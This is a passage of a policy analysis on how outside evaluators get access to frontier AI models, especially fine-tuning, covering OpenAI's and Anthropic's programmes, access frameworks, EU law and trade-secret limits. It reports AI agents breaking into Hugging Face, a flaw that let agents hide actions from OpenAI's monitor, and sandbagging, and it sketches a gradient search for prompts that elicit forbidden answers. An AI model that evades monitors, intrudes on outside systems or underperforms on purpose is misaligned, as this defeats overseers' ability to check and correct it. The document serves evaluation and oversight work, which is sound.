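None of the four descriptions specifically mentions training code. METR's comes closest to allowing fine-tuning, because METR sets its own priorities within the chosen run and can repeat and refine its elicitation experiments. Such an experiment could equally be a short fine-tuning job or a new prompt. OpenAI's list of what METR receives suggests prompting, because it consists of samples from checkpoints, records of the model's attempts during training and testing, and monitoring records.

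Goodfire may influence training more than the others do, but it would do so on OpenAI's behalf. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve their models. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

Transluce's staff will have six weeks from early December and may use some of their own tools and tests. They can ask for more access during that time, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how any refusals affected its conclusions. If Transluce asked to fine-tune a model, the public would learn whether OpenAI agreed. The public might not learn what the fine-tuning showed, because Transluce can't publish findings about models that only OpenAI's staff use. Those findings would go to the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees OpenAI on behalf of its foundation's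 board.

Outside assessors lack permission and a suitable interface for fine-tuning. Time and computing power are not the obstacle, because some of the jobs that unlocked hidden skills in earlier experiments took about an hour on one processor. Even the shortest of these pilots is long enough for many such jobs.

### Altman's pledge and METR's proposal

In September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, vowed that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the November programme falls far short of that promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed free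 to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied to the critics that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to more employees.

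The November terms still go beyond what OpenAI offered earlier in the year. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it could prompt the finished model and a "railfree" version, and read the model's full reasoning. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a deeper pilot that began in July. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood spent three weeks examining the system that monitors OpenAI's AI agents for misbehaviour. They could read the company's code and internal documents, and they interviewed about a dozen of its researchers and engineers.

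That pilot found an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. Fine-tuning would not have revealed it, because the flaw was in the monitoring system and not in a model's weights. But reading code doesn't show how well a model could answer questions about pathogens after ten more training steps.

In October, METR proposed broader access that would cover both. Mother Jones quotes METR's view that people running independent experiments would ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", including training code. An assessor with the training code and machines to run it on could fine-tune a model without asking the owner to do it. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the scope it agreed with METR is narrower than METR's proposal.

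Access like an employee's is also more than a fine-tuning test needs. Most of the companies' own researchers probably work on machines with access to the weights, and an assessor who did the same could copy them. An interface like Tinker's would avoid this and keep the assessor away from the company's code and messages. It would give the assessor less access to the company than METR proposed, but more power over the model than the November terms clearly grant.

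### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic has given outside assessors more access than OpenAI has. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and employee-level access, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The METR employees' tools and systems are broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

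The published accounts don't say whether METR may fine-tune Claude, but the comparison with Anthropic's risk teams suggests that it may be allowed to. Anthropic's staff fine-tuned Claude 3 in 2024 when testing it for dangerous abilities. If the risk teams still have the tools for this, METR's staff may have them too. Of the arrangements announced so far, METR's is the most likely to permit fine-tuning by outsiders.

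*Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, a UA.News article relaying a TechCrunch report, describes a three-tier system in which METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. Bottom-tier evaluators, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Middle-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. METR can also publish without approval, but Anthropic may ask it to remove customer data, legally privileged information and details of a model's architecture. METR can then say publicly what kind of information it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

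The rule on architecture would slightly affect a report on fine-tuning. If METR wrote that a rank-16 adapter for one square matrix contained 262,144 numbers, anyone could calculate the matrix's width as 262,144 / (2 × 16), or 8,192. METR could leave out the adapter's size and still publish the score.

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for this work and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. An open letter from evaluators argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Transluce has avoided part of this problem by taking no money from OpenAI, only computing time, equipment and office space.

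### Frameworks disagree on what kind of access fine-tuning is

A company could promise "white-box access" and still refuse fine-tuning, because published frameworks classify fine-tuning differently. Black-box access means sending the model prompts and reading its answers. White-box access includes the model's internals, such as its weights, activity and gradients. Grey-box access falls between the two. Outside-the-box access covers related material, such as the developer's training data, code and internal test results.

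Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access. A task force of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, counts it as grey-box. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) classes it as outside-the-box access.

Each label fits one aspect of fine-tuning. It can seem like a white-box method because it changes the weights. But the inspector doesn't have to see the weights, so an interface like Tinker's resembles grey-box access. The job also uses the developer's training systems, which are not part of the model.

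Apollo Research has a different scheme for assessing training runs, which goes from testing checkpoints to inspecting training data to reviewing the training process. The scheme sorts access by what the evaluator examines, so it has no obvious category for an evaluator who wants to change the model.

Agreements should therefore list the permitted operations instead of relying on a label such as "white-box access". For fine-tuning, the list would cover who supplies the examples, who chooses the loss and the learning rate, how many steps the inspector may order, which answers the inspector may read and who keeps the adapter. Two companies could both claim to offer white-box access but differ on all of these terms.

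### What European law says about fine-tuning

Private assessors depend on a company's invitation, but the European Commission has the legal power to request access. Under Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose AI model when the developer's documents don't settle whether it complies with the Act, or when the Office is investigating a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and can request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". If the developer fails to provide access, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

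Article 92 does not mention fine-tuning or any other change to a model. A training interface could count as a further technical means of access, and it would reveal less than source code, which the article does mention. But a developer could object that access to a model means access to the model as it stands, not to a modified version.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, is more explicit. Its safety and security chapter lists fine-tuning as one way to avoid underestimating a model's abilities and to reduce the risk of sandbagging. Evaluators must be at least as skilled at drawing out the model's abilities as the people who might misuse it. The Code also lists gradients among the things evaluation teams may need, where appropriate.

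Under the Code, signatories should normally bring in independent evaluators in addition to running their own tests, and give those evaluators adequate access. The Code leaves open whether adequate access includes directing a training job. A developer that keeps its weights secret could argue that evaluators don't need to fine-tune the model because misusers can't. That argument is incomplete because, like OpenAI's framework, it covers only misusers.

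European rules on modified models would hardly restrict an inspector. Commission guidelines from 2025 suggest treating a company that modifies someone else's model as a new provider, with its own legal duties, only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training computation. For gpt-oss-120b, that would be about 700,000 processor-hours. However, the AI Act mainly concerns models on the European market, so a model used only by the developer's own staff could be outside the AI Office's authority.

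### The case for gradients and fine-tuning

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) give the best-known argument for more access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They argue that an auditor who can only send prompts has to search for failures by trial and error and can't tell how many remain. Access to gradients makes the search far more efficient.

A language model turns each token of a prompt into a list of numbers, e, before processing it. If an auditor wants to know which change to the prompt would make a forbidden answer more likely, the gradient gives an estimate for every possible replacement:

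change in loss ≈ (e_new − e_old)·∇_e L

Here L is the loss on the forbidden answer, so the auditor looks for the replacement with the most negative result. A 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens allow about 2.6 million single-token replacements. An auditor without gradients would have to try them one at a time. With gradients, one backward pass gives rough estimates for all of them, and the auditor tests only the most promising ones.

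The server can run this whole search and return only the best prompts, so the owner doesn't have to release any gradients. Casper and colleagues make a similar suggestion for audits in general: companies could let auditors run white-box methods through remote interfaces without taking the weights, let them work on site, and add legal protections like those that cover auditors in other industries.

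They argue that fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompts miss, and that it shows what a model could do after someone modifies it. Experiments since then have mostly supported them, especially those on unlearned models. This is a weaker reason for outsiders to direct the training, because a developer could run the same jobs itself and publish the scores. Outsiders add most when the developer benefits from a low score or lacks examples that the outsiders have.

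### Trade secrets and limits on staff

Companies worry most that assessors will carry secrets to their competitors. In October, Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. The companies were also discussing whether to have employees watch the evaluators as they work, and whether to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

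OpenAI had already supervised outside researchers closely in its summer pilot. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers from METR and Redwood had escorts on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. The protocols for the November assessments also cover cool-off periods, and OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team.

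Both limits would cause problems for fine-tuning tests. An observer sitting beside the inspector can read training examples and test questions that the inspector may want to keep from the owner. A ban on working at two companies would be hard on small organisations, because few people know both how to train large models and how to test them for dangerous abilities. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it would need two separate teams. The ban would also make it harder for one person to run the same job on both companies' models and compare the results.

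The fear of leaks is reasonable, but it is a stronger argument against access that companies have already granted than against fine-tuning. Someone who reads OpenAI's code for three weeks may learn methods that would improve a competitor's next model, whereas an inspector who sends examples through a closed interface learns how one model responds to them and perhaps a few facts about its design. The model's answers are a greater risk, but the owner can limit how many it releases.

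Reuters also describes how a company's secrets may overlap with the evidence for a risk, a conflict that no rule about staff can resolve. Suppose an assessor finds that a model's skill with pathogens comes from one unusual dataset. The company would want to keep the dataset secret, but readers of the assessment need to know about it to judge whether the next model will have the same skill. The score alone from a fine-tuning test is much easier to publish, since it doesn't disclose how the company produced the ability.

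The companies dispute part of Reuters' account. Anthropic said that the evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods, conclusions and publications, while it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it doesn't seek to approve the full text of reports. Its November terms let it request redactions but allow Apollo and Transluce to explain how the redactions affect their conclusions. After the summer pilot, by contrast, METR and Redwood could publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions.

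Rumman Chowdhury, a former American science envoy for AI, says companies also have a less visible form of leverage over what evaluators report, because evaluators know they need the company's permission to come back. METR and Redwood admitted that a related concern, that they might deter companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, influenced their judgement calls in writing and redacting their report on the Hugging Face attack.

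Fine-tuning tests can reduce this pressure, because the two sides can agree on the job, the threshold and publication of the score before anyone knows the result. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. A developer might use that time to suppress a newly discovered ability. The inspector would then have to repeat the fine-tuning to find out whether the ability was gone or only hidden.

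### Write access and diminishing returns

Fine-tuning also raises a concern about misuse, which has little to do with trade secrets. The RUSI task force rates the risks of write access, meaning permission to change a model and not just examine it. An inspector with write access could in principle plant a backdoor in a model that customers use, or produce a version that no longer refuses requests and helps with weapons.

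The severity of these risks depends on what the inspector can write to. If the server trains a temporary adapter on a separate copy, a backdoor would disappear when the owner deletes the adapter, and the model that customers use would never change. The second risk would remain for as long as the adapter existed. A single rating for all write access doesn't distinguish a temporary adapter from a permanent change to a model in use, so an agreement should assess them separately.

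Another argument against fine-tuning is that inspectors may not need it. Goyal, Cen and Ho found diminishing returns from giving evaluators more access. If each additional permission reveals less than the one before, a company could fairly grant the least burdensome ones and refuse the rest. But Goyal, Cen and Ho did not test fine-tuning, and there is good reason to doubt that the pattern extends to it. When Che and colleagues attacked models that had been trained to unlearn certain knowledge, changing the model usually revealed far more than prompting it did.

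The finding of diminishing returns is more useful for deciding what else to give an inspector who can already fine-tune a model. Such an inspector might gain little from readings of the model's internal activity, which the blue team in the AI Security Institute's game had and mostly distrusted. If so, a company could offer a training interface in exchange for tighter limits on other access. Nobody has yet compared these combinations of access directly.

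### When the inspector is a foreign state

The case for fine-tuning is stronger when the inspector works for a rival government. A state has no reason to accept the owner's tests, and interviews would tell it little because the owner could choose and coach the employees. Internal messages would be no more useful, because staff who knew that foreign inspectors would read them could write with those readers in mind. Brundage and colleagues describe levels of assurance, the highest of which is continuous verification designed to withstand deception. A fine-tuning score can contribute to that level only if the inspector can verify the run.

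Companies also worry more about stolen secrets when the inspector works for a rival state, and several of their safeguards stop working. A ban on working at two companies is meant to keep an evaluator from helping a competitor, but a government inspector can obey it and still report everything to the intelligence services. Non-disclosure agreements and cooling-off periods also fail, because no court can enforce them against a rival state. Physical controls such as escorts and devices that stay on site still work, as does an interface that returns very little information.

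Control over publication hardly matters, because the inspector reports to its own government. The owner can't redact what the inspector already knows, so it has to decide beforehand what the interface will show. It could not, for example, let the inspector see the model's architecture and later ask to have it removed from the report, as Anthropic can with METR.

Diminishing returns are a poor argument against deeper access when inspections are between rival states. Even if modest access reveals most problems in ordinary models, a state that knows exactly what its rival may examine can hide an ability where the rival can't look. The risks of write access also differ. The owner has less reason to worry about a dangerous adapter, because it stays on the owner's machines, but the inspector has more reason to worry that its examples could teach the owner how to bring out an ability it hadn't found.

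A state depends less on invitations than a private assessor does. If two states inspect each other, one that refuses access to its own models may lose access to the other's. This deters refusal only while both have models worth inspecting. A state whose models are far ahead gives up more than it gains and may prefer no inspections.

The European Commission, a foreign authority, already has a claim to examine American models. Its power depends on companies wanting to sell in Europe, and a company that found a request for fine-tuning access intolerable could withdraw its model from that market. Neither the United States nor China has comparable leverage over models the other develops for its own use.
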